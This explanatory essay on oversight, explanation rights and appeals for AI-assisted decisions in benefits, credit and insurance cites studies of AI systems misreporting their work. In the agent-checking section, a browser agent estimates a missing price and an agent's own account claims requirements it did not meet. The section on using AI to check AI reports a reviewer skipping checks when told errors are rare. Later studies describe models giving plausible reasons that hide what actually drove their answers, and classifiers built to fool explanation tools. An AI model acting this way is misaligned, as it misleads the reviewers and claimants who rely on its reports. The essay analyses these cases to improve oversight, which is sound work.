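A reviewer checking the woman's claim in March needs less information than an investigator does in October, but needs it within 30 minutes. An explanation of the AI's answer may help the reviewer, but early experiments found that explanations could also backfire. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations did help when they made an answer easier to check.

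The AI systems in those experiments are out of date, but the difference between the two results still matters for design. When a system states that a claimant earns too much, a link to the pay slip behind the figure lets the reviewer check whether that is true, while the statement alone just gives the reviewer a reason to agree.

Suppose that such links shorten each check at the example office from 30 minutes to 20 and reviewers still catch 70% of errors. Checking every decision then costs $2 million instead of $3 million, and the cost per error caught falls from about $2,140 to $1,430. If a wrong decision costs a claimant $1,500, a check is worth its cost once the chance of error reaches 1.9%, rather than 2.9%, so the average decision, which has a 2% chance of being wrong, is now just worth checking.

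Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a more general reason to invest in cheaper checking. In his model, a checker who searches for V minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find one. A sensible checker stops when another minute of searching costs more than it is expected to save. At that point the share of results that are still wrong is

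κ / (c − R),

where c is the cost of a missed error and R the cost of repairing one, both in minutes. If errors take five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to put right later, the share is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

According to the formula, people spend less time checking a more accurate AI, so the share of decisions still wrong after checking stays the same, as long as the AI errs often enough to be worth checking. Halving the time it takes to find an error halves that share. This result assumes that checkers know the AI's true error rate, and it holds only approximately if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve from the one in the formula.

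### Three studies of people checking an agent

Links and summaries do not always have this effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an AI agent operates a web browser for the user. The system lists the agent's steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

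Participants in the first study used the ordinary display and had several tasks at once. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

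The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" design gave a written answer with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Design | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
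| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The tasks differed between designs, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' comments are perhaps more informative, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart easily gives that impression because it doesn't show how well the agent carried out each step.

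For the third study, the researchers built a new display that combined the specification with the full list of steps and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged finished tasks correctly 73% of the time with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small and uncertain to mean much. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the old one. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

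With only 12 participants, the estimates are rough, and the rise in confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. The checklists may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside it.

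A benefits office could avoid that by leaving the boxes empty until the reviewer has looked at the evidence. Its screen should also list the AI's assumptions and the documents it looked for but didn't find. Participants valued both, and neither appears in an ordinary list of completed steps.

### Using AI to check AI

The office could also have a second AI do some of the checking. Lijo tested this with short financial briefs, each containing nine figures about three companies. A small Claude model wrote the drafts, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them, such as a number from the wrong quarter. A larger Claude model reviewed the drafts and could look up lines in the companies' published accounts. Nine lookups were enough to check every figure.

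The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each level was tested on 25 faulty drafts. Reading a draft without the accounts therefore did not help find the errors here, however capable the model. A human reviewer likewise needs the claim file to find such errors.

When the AI reviewer could choose how much to check, it nearly always made either nine lookups or none, depending on the error rate stated in its instructions. In one test, 30% of the drafts were wrong. Reviewers told the true rate let no errors through. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no lookups, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. An AI reviewer can thus be as lax as a person when told to expect few errors, but the remedy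 is simpler because the office can require all nine lookups every time without paying a bonus.

Lijo also compared the two-model arrangement with the larger model working alone. Using two models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Neither setup let an error through. The small model had made no mistakes of its own in 140 drafts, so the review corrected nothing. But the experiment's 564 sessions would have cost only $9.27 at list prices, less than two cents each.

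### When two models make the same mistake

The experimenter chose Lijo's planted errors, so they don't show whether one Claude model would catch a mistake that both are prone to make. This matters because models from one family may share training data, methods and gaps in knowledge. If one misreads an unusual pay slip, the other may misread it in the same way and confirm the result. On Yorke's 191 questions, eight set-ups of one model agreed with one another but disagreed with the human coders, which comparing the set-ups alone would not have revealed.

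Discussion between models doesn't necessarily help. Seck summarises a study by Gu and colleagues that covered 3,600 medical cases and six systems in which several AI agents confer. Agents sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer because their underlying models had the same weakness. In 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the dataset, the group suppressed a correct minority opinion.

To see how shared errors would affect the example office, suppose an AI reviewer costs 20 cents per decision. It flags 70% of the wrong decisions it can recognise and mistakenly flags 1% of correct ones. People then check the flagged cases at $30 each and correct 80% of the real errors among them, the rate assumed in the earlier food-assistance simulation.

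| | The models' errors are unrelated | The models share half of their errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 1,400 | 700 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 980 | 980 |
| Errors corrected | 1,120 | 560 |
| Errors left | 880 | 1,440 |
| Total cost | about $91,000 | about $70,000 |
| Cost per error corrected | about $82 | about $126 |

AI review is worth trying because, even in the worse case, it takes far less work per error caught than having people check everything. But the office can't tell from the flags which case it is in, and a manager who sees fewer flags may conclude that the first AI is doing well.

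To be independent, the AI reviewer should come from a different developer, work from the original documents rather than the first AI's summary, and reach its own answer before it sees the first AI's. Models from different developers may still share training data, so the office should also measure how much their blind spots overlap. It could compare how often the reviewer catches errors that people invented with how often it catches the first AI's real past mistakes. A reviewer that catches 70% of the invented errors but 35% of the real ones probably shares about half of the first AI's blind spots. As with planted cases, the real mistakes should come from a random sample of cases that people decided without AI help.

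### The price of detailed records

Storage is rarely the main expense for an office of this size. If each decision left 50 megabytes of documents and screen images, a year's records would fill five terabytes and cost $1,500 a year to store, assuming a price of $25 per terabyte a month. By contrast, each minute per case that reviewers spend on notes adds $100,000 a year in staff time. The office should therefore collect what it can automatically and ask for written reasons only when a reviewer overrides the AI or a case is serious.

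Systems that make very large numbers of decisions need to be more selective about what they record. Solozobov proposes basic time-stamped entries for every decision, fuller records for a sample of those that cross a risk threshold, and complete records for high-stakes ones. The proposal is based on published performance figures for logging systems, not on a trial in a working agency.

Privacy is a harder constraint. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs may expose workers' actions, private records and passwords to developers or auditors who don't need them. It recommends limiting what the logs are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept, and having a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. If managers used the timestamps to rank reviewers by speed, as in the scorecard Cigna reportedly sent its doctors, the record would discourage the careful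 work it was meant to document.

Protection against tampering can also conflict with privacy. A common method is to add a digital fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one, so that any later change can be detected. But the GDPR can require an organisation to erase personal data, which is impossible in a record that nobody can alter. Organisations usually compromise by keeping the personal data in an ordinary database and only the fingerprints in the permanent record. The office can then erase a claimant's file, but after that it can no longer reconstruct her case.

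Developers may refuse to share prompts, thresholds or model details because competitors could copy them. Some secrecy also protects the office, since a fraudster who knew which income pattern triggers a check could avoid it. The office could have the developer deposit the full configuration with a third party and send the office a fingerprint of it with each decision. An auditor with access to the deposit could later confirm which version refused the woman's claim, without the office seeing the developer's secrets.

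## The right to an explanation

The woman whose claim the office refused never sees the developer's deposit. What she can demand depends on her right to an explanation, which is a legal right to be told how or why the office reached its decision. The EU, the US and the UK all have laws that grant some form of this right, but they differ on which decisions they cover and what counts as an explanation.

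### Four explanations of one refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a points system. Everyone starts with 200 points. An applicant gains 4 points for each $1,000 of yearly income and 10 for each year in the same job. They lose 1 point for each percent of their credit card limit in use and 30 for each missed payment. The bank lends to anyone with at least 250 points.

One applicant earns $32,000, has been in her job for two years and uses 90% of her card limit. Her credit file shows one missed payment. She scores 200 + 128 + 20 − 90 − 30 = 228, so the bank refuses her. It could explain the refusal in four ways:

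| Kind of explanation | What the bank tells her | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works in general | It scores income, time in the job, card use and missed payments, and lends at 250 points | Judge whether the method is reasonable |
| The main reasons in her case | High card use cost her 90 points and a missed payment cost her 30 | See what counted against her |
| What would have changed the result | She would have got the loan with card use of 68%, an income of $37,500 or no missed payment | Decide what to change before she applies again |
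| The evidence | A credit agency reported a missed payment in May on a particular store account | Notice that the account isn't hers, and dispute it |

The bank can give the first explanation before anyone applies, but it can give the other three only after it has scored her. Researchers call the third a counterfactual explanation because it describes a case that differs from the real one.

These explanations can lead an applicant to take different steps. Card use lowered her score the most, so if she knew only the main reasons, she would probably start paying off the card. But if the missed payment belongs to a stranger with a similar name, correcting that smaller item would raise her score to 258, enough for the loan. She can discover the mistake only if the bank tells her which account it relied on.

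Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, found the same difference between a factor's weight and its effect on the result. Using census data as a stand-in for job applications, Barach tried to predict which decisions would change if the software treated an applicant as a member of the advantaged group. The share of the score that came from traits such as sex, race and age predicted this worse than guessing, at 0.265 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because a factor's share ignores how close the applicant is to the threshold. The number of points by which the score shifted predicted it far better, at 0.963. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shift in points is part of the test for whether a decision changes, and Barach was evaluating his own tool. The low figure is more useful, since many explanation tools rank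 factors by their share.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention explanations, and although Recital 71 in the law's preamble does, recitals guide interpretation and create no duties of their own. Article 15 lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these automated decisions.

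In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Legislators had dropped that right from the binding text during drafting, and they read Article 15 as requiring only a general account of how the system works. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it must at least enable people to use their rights. A borrower who is refused a loan can't contest much if she knows only that the bank scores income and card use.

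In 2017, Edwards and Veale doubted that an explanation was the right remedy. They thought that people harmed by an automated decision mostly want something done about it, and that outside audits of the system's inputs and outputs might help them more than an explanation would.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first addressed a gap in the law's coverage in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then refused. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or end a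 contract. Without the ruling, the agency could have said that it had not made the decision, and the bank could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated.

The word "solely" still creates an odd incentive, because an office could escape the duty to explain its decisions by improving its human reviews. Under European regulators' guidelines, a token human gesture does not count as involvement, so Article 22 still applies to an office whose staff sign off everything unread. If the staff start checking each case properly, the office may fall outside Article 22 and may then no longer owe a claimant an explanation under Article 15 of why it refused her.

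### A €10 phone contract

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), settled most of the argument about whether the right exists. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her uncreditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested her credit standing was very good.

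An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law by not explaining its logic. That decision became final, but the agency sent CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the decision because it considered the duty fulfilled. A second Austrian court then had to work out exactly what information the agency owed her. Its expert proposed that the agency disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could verify the information. The court put its questions to the CJEU in 2022.

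The February 2025 judgment grants "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and its result. The reasoning resembles Selbst and Powles's argument that people who don't understand a decision cannot properly contest it. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in a form she can understand, even if the system is complex. A formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

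For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (the third row of the loan table). The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the ruling, adds that people must be able to understand both which data the company used and how it used them. The fourth kind of explanation comes from a different part of Article 15, which entitles people to a copy of their personal data so that they can check it. CK was therefore also entitled to the profile that led to the refusal, and to an explanation of why it differed from the favorable result the agency had sent her.

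The agency had also argued that its methods were a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business secret, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

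This right is strong on paper. It covers three of the four kinds of explanation and gives access to much of the fourth. But CK waited more than five years after her first victory for an answer about a €10 contract, and the case then went back to Vienna. She also still depends on the agency's honesty. The Austrian court had worried that a right to information nobody can verify is worthless, since a company could give false information. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's full list, so it is mainly up to courts and regulators to check whether an explanation is true, and they need the kind of records described earlier.

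### The AI Act, and the attempt to rewrite Article 22

Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of the gap left by the word "solely", because it applies even when a human makes the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 gives this right only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and it doesn't expressly require the deployer to explain what would have changed the result. The article already applies, unlike the Act's logging duties.

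French law has required more of public bodies since 2016. Citizens can ask how far an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them, which data it processed and where the data came from, which parameters it applied to their situation and how it weighted them, and what operations it carried out. The right also covers algorithms that only support an official's decision. This is probably the most useful wording of any law discussed here for a benefits office, because a claimant can compare each item with her own papers.

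The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, in a different part of the Digital Omnibus from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects to how the proposal treats necessity. She argues that if the test depends on how a company has designed its service, automation can become legally justified "simply because the business model depends on it". She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that opposes much of the package. The EU's data protection regulators also want to keep the ban in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

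National governments seem to have moved towards the critics' position. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents them, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later draft put the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, into a recital.

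A less publicised change could affect the right of access in Article 15. The Commission wanted to help organisations refuse abusive requests for personal data. The regulators replied in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement that using this right for purposes other than data protection should not count towards abuse. This matters to anyone who requests their file to challenge a decision against them. The position the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 is narrower than a test based on the requester's purpose. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the organisation. None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had agreed their own position.

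### Reasons for refusal in American law

American credit law took a more practical approach decades before the GDPR. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or that the refusal followed internal policy. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so lenders can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

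Lenders usually meet the duty with standard phrases, such as "balances on bankcard or revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits". That phrase is true of the applicant in the example, but she can't learn from it that 68% would have been low enough, or that a stranger's missed payment is on her file.

As credit models grew more complex, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to keep the reasons lenders give for their decisions meaningful. It stated in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a decision. In 2023 it added that lenders must not choose the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what they bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other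 guidance documents. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B did not change, so lenders still owe specific reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's written guidance on applying the rule to complex models.

Colorado is extending notices to other fields. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, due to apply from 1 January 2027, covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision, even one made by a person. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it in plain language. On request, it must also supply the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has passed these on. People can have wrong data corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores",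 and can ask for a human review where commercially reasonable.

Colorado requires deployers to keep records of their compliance for three years, while the EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for logs. But Colorado's rule on trade secrets gives people less protection than the CJEU's, because a deployer may decide for itself to withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person that it has withheld something.

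The statute requires a description of the technology's role but not the reasons for the result. The state's first draft rules, filed in August 2026, would have required specific principal reasons, and a deployer that could not explain them accurately would have broken the rules, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the revised draft of 6 October dropped the separate duty to give principal reasons, although several examples still use the phrase. Under that draft, an employer could tell a rejected applicant exactly how much an automated score counted relative to the interviewers' scores without explaining why the automated score was low. The change affects refused borrowers less because federal law still entitles them to reasons.

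In a cover letter cited in the same Mondaq article, the state's Department of Law says the Act does not bind state and local governments. On that reading, a public benefits office in Colorado would not have to give claimants an explanation under the Act, even though public benefits are one of the fields it covers. The rules were still in draft at the hearing on 26 October. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified there, having already joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. Enforcement also depends on a pending lawsuit involving the AI company xAI.

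### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without showing that one of the old exceptions applies. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

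The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. This addresses token human review more directly than the GDPR does, but organisations have the same incentive to use real reviewers, because doing so takes their decisions outside the safeguards. The Act doesn't specify how much information about a decision is enough. British courts may take account of the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling but don't have to follow it.

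### Statements of reasons by the million

Social media platforms make far more decisions than lenders and benefits agencies do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible, cuts off payments or suspends an account to send the user a "statement of reasons". In it, the platform must describe the restriction, how long it lasts and where it applies, and give the facts behind it. The platform must also identify the law or contract term the user allegedly broke, say whether it used automation to find the post or decide on it, and explain how to challenge the decision. All but small platforms must also send a copy without personal data to a public database run by the European Commission.

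Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed the 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023. That is about 3.5 million a day. At one minute per statement, the platforms would need nearly 8,000 people working every day, so software has to write almost all of the statements.

Platforms followed the database's structure only in part, partly because it did not fit everything they had to report. The researchers also found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent with the platforms' own transparency reports, most of all at X. Kaushal and colleagues, who studied 131 million statements from November 2023, concluded that the database increased transparency somewhat but left platforms a great deal of discretion over what they disclosed. Both studies cover the system's first months, and platforms may have improved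 since.

A user whose video is removed learns little from a standard sentence about a breach of the terms of service. But because every statement has the same fields, outsiders can count the statements, compare platforms and find contradictions that no single user could see. A benefits office could cheaply allow the same scrutiny by putting a coded reason in each refusal letter and publishing monthly totals. A welfare charity could then notice a sudden rise in refusals for "undeclared income".

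### Do the people who receive explanations understand them?

Most of the evidence comes from volunteers who judged invented decisions, so it can't show how someone reads a letter telling them their income has been cut off. It does suggest that explanations can help people understand an algorithm. In an online experiment about university admissions, Cheng and colleagues (2019) found that people understood an algorithm better when they could see its inner workings, and better still when they could change an applicant's details and watch the result. The interactive version took more time, and neither approach made people trust the algorithm more.

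Counterfactual explanations, the kind the CJEU suggested, have a mixed record. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 volunteers predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations predicted better than those given no explanation, but no better than those told what caused each decision. Yet they were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted them more. They also understood yes-or-no factors, such as a missed payment, more readily than those on a sliding scale, such as card use.

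People may even be content with an explanation that contains no information. In a laboratory study with 30 participants, Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave some users of a diet app real reasons for its recommendations and others empty ones. The two groups reported similar trust. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference, but it is a reason to be wary of using satisfaction surveys to evaluate refusal letters.

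A person may also understand an explanation without being able to act on it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) pointed out several hidden assumptions in the advice to change one factor. The borrower may be able to raise her income only by changing jobs, and she would then lose the 20 points for time in her current one. With a new job at $37,500, she would score 230 and fail again. The advice also assumes that the bank will still use the same model when she reapplies. If it has raised the threshold to 260 by then, she will be refused even though she has paid down her card to 68%.

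An office could test its letters much as it tests its reviewers. It would give each volunteer pay slips and a refusal letter based on a deliberately wrong income figure. Paying 200 volunteers $25 each would cost $5,000, plus preparation, and the office could estimate the share who notice the error to within about seven percentage points. If only 20% noticed, the office could redesign the letter and test it again.

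### What explanations cost

The cost of compliance depends mostly on whether software or a caseworker writes the explanation. If half of the example office's 100,000 decisions are refusals, it sends 50,000 refusal letters a year. Software can fill in a template from stored data for almost nothing. If a caseworker spent five minutes on each letter, the office would pay $250,000 a year. If each wrong refusal would have cost the claimant $1,500, the letters would have to get about 167 of them corrected to justify that expense, or one in 12 of the office's errors. If each would have cost $20,000, 13 corrections would be enough. Both correction counts leave out the cost of handling the challenges.

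Explaining refusals only on request is cheaper. If one refused claimant in 20 asked and each answer took half an hour, it would cost $75,000. But someone who doesn't suspect a mistake has no reason to ask, and the letter might have made her suspect one. A sensible compromise is to automatically send every refused claimant a list of the facts used in the decision, and have a caseworker explain it on request.

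Figures on compliance costs are scarce. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost. The Chamber also wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. It represents the companies that would pay, but its complaint about the missing analysis is fair, and supporters of the rules would benefit from one too.

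Businesses also worry that people will use explanations to game their decisions. If the borrower knows that her card balance affects her score, she could pay off the card the day before the credit agency records the balance and borrow the money again the day after. Her score would rise although her finances had not changed. If she instead reduced her debt, she would be a better customer for the bank. The danger is greatest where people can change a factor without changing what it is meant to measure, as with the signals that trigger a fraud check. Colorado does not require disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud prevention. The case for secrecy is weaker for benefit rules, because the conditions for a benefit are already in published law.

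Handling trade secret claims takes more work under the European approach, where an authority or a court may have to examine each disputed claim, than in Colorado, where the company judges its own claim. Much of the conflict between trade secrets and explanations would disappear if explanations focused on the person's own data. For example, a bank can tell an applicant that it counted a missed payment on a store account without revealing how it weighs missed payments for anyone else.

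### Must an understandable model be less accurate?

A duty to explain also encourages organisations to use models that are easier to explain. People have long disagreed about whether such models are less accurate. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict in prediction, and many engineers still assume they do.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data organised into meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments. She recommended that institutions use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain "black boxes", models too complex for a person to follow. She argued that a second, simpler model used to explain a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box.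 She also pointed to a three-line rule that predicts rearrest from age, sex and prior offences about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. In a competition set by the credit-scoring company FICO, her team built an interpretable loan model that performed about as well as black boxes. More generally, she argues that when many different models predict about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

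Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial cases that two popular explanation tools use to test a model. The tools then attributed the classifiers' decisions to harmless factors. An organisation that wanted to hide discrimination could satisfy a duty to explain in this way, but its explanation would not meet the CJEU's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied".

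Rudin's critics make two points. The first is that her best examples involve tables with a modest number of columns, while for images, speech and free text, large neural networks perform far better than any model a person could follow line by line. The second is that a simple model may not be understandable either. A linear formula with 200 factors is as opaque to most readers as a neural network. Bell and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood models in two public-policy settings and found that black boxes could be as explainable as supposedly interpretable models, partly because extra information confused people. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes.

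A benefits office could use a language model to read pay slips and extract the income figure, and then apply the benefit rules with ordinary software that anyone can follow. Most errors would then probably occur in reading the pay slips, and a claimant could find them by comparing the extracted figure with her own pay slip. The office should not ask the language model to justify a refusal afterwards. In an experiment with older language models, Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the examples given to the models so that the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

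If a simpler model is less accurate, the office can calculate how much better its checks must become to compensate. Suppose the error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, which adds 500 wrong decisions a year. Reviewers currently check every decision and catch 70% of errors, leaving 600 a year uncorrected. To leave no more than that with the simpler model, they would have to catch 76%. The office could test whether they do by planting cases with known errors among those they review.

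## Appeals to an independent reviewer

A claimant who spots a wrong income figure in her refusal letter still needs someone with the power to correct it. An appeal lets the affected person start a review. The example office doesn't have to guess which decisions to review, because people who know their own circumstances point out the mistakes. But appeals don't reveal mistakes that nobody challenges.

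### From notice to remedy

Suppose a benefits office ends a woman's benefit because its AI has misread her pay slips. For an appeal to help her, she needs notice of the decision and of her right to appeal, and reasons specific enough to show her what to dispute. She has to file in time, with whatever evidence the office asks for. While she waits, the office either suspends the decision and keeps paying her or applies it at once. Someone outside the original chain of decision-making then has to decide the case from the evidence, rather than ask only whether the first decision was reasonable. If she wins, she needs a remedy, such as the missing payments. Finally, the office has to find out what caused the mistake and correct the system.

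Suspending a decision during an appeal is the step institutions have most reason to resist. If a benefit is worth $500 a month and appeals take three months, paying 100 people while they wait costs $150,000. If 70 of them lose, the office has to recover $105,000 from people who may have spent it. Without suspension, the other 30 go three months without money they were entitled to. The choice is easier when the office is demanding repayment of a debt, because suspending the demand only delays payment.

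### What appeals correct, and what they cost

Suppose that all 2,000 of the office's yearly errors are wrong refusals and that nobody checks decisions before they take effect. If one in ten of the wronged people appeals and eight in ten of those win, appeals correct 160 errors and leave 1,840. Fairer hearings would help little, because 1,800 errors would remain even if every wronged person who appealed won. Appeals also don't correct errors in a claimant's favour, because people don't appeal when they are paid too much.

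Some people whom the office refused correctly will also appeal. If half of the 100,000 decisions are refusals, 48,000 people were refused correctly, and if 1% of them appeal, they add 480 appeals, for a total of 680. Each appeal takes three hours and costs $180, so together they cost about $122,000 a year, or $765 per error corrected, roughly a third of the $2,140 it costs to catch an error by checking every decision.

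Appeals look cheap partly because claimants do much of the work. If each of the 680 appellants spends ten hours on forms and evidence, they contribute 6,800 unpaid hours. If a wrong refusal costs a claimant $1,500, the 1,840 uncorrected errors cost claimants $2.76 million, which does not appear in the office's accounts.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

In this example, 24% of appeals succeed although only 4% of refusals are wrong. Let w be the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wronged people who appeal, s the share of those who win, and b the share of correctly refused people who appeal. If nobody in the last group wins, the success rate is

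w × a × s / (w × a + (1 − w) × b).

The result depends heavily on b, which has nothing to do with how well the AI works:

| Correctly refused people who appeal | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 248 | 160 | 65% | 4% |
| 1% | 680 | 160 | 24% | 4% |
| 5% | 2,600 | 160 | 6% | 4% |

A high success rate for appeals may mean only that people with weak cases don't appeal. An office still needs to review a random sample of its decisions to learn its error rate.

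### Medicare Advantage

In the United States, Medicare Advantage insurers, such as UnitedHealth, require doctors to get approval for some kinds of care in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of these requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. About 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

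These figures cover all denials, not only those influenced by AI. They measure how often insurers change their own decisions, because the first appeal goes to the insurer that denied the care. An independent reviewer sees the case only if the insurer upholds its denial.

The pattern varies greatly with the kind of care. The table combines the overall figures with federal inspectors' findings on care after a hospital stay, as summarised in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the product of the previous two.

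| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Success rates range from 36% to 95%, but in every row more than four-fifths of denials still stand after appeals. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives more detail on nursing facilities in June 2024. The contractor naviHealth, whose nH Predict tool is at issue in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, handled half of the requests. When patients appealed its denials, insurers reversed 97% of them. The inspectors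 concluded that some patients had been refused necessary care and were concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

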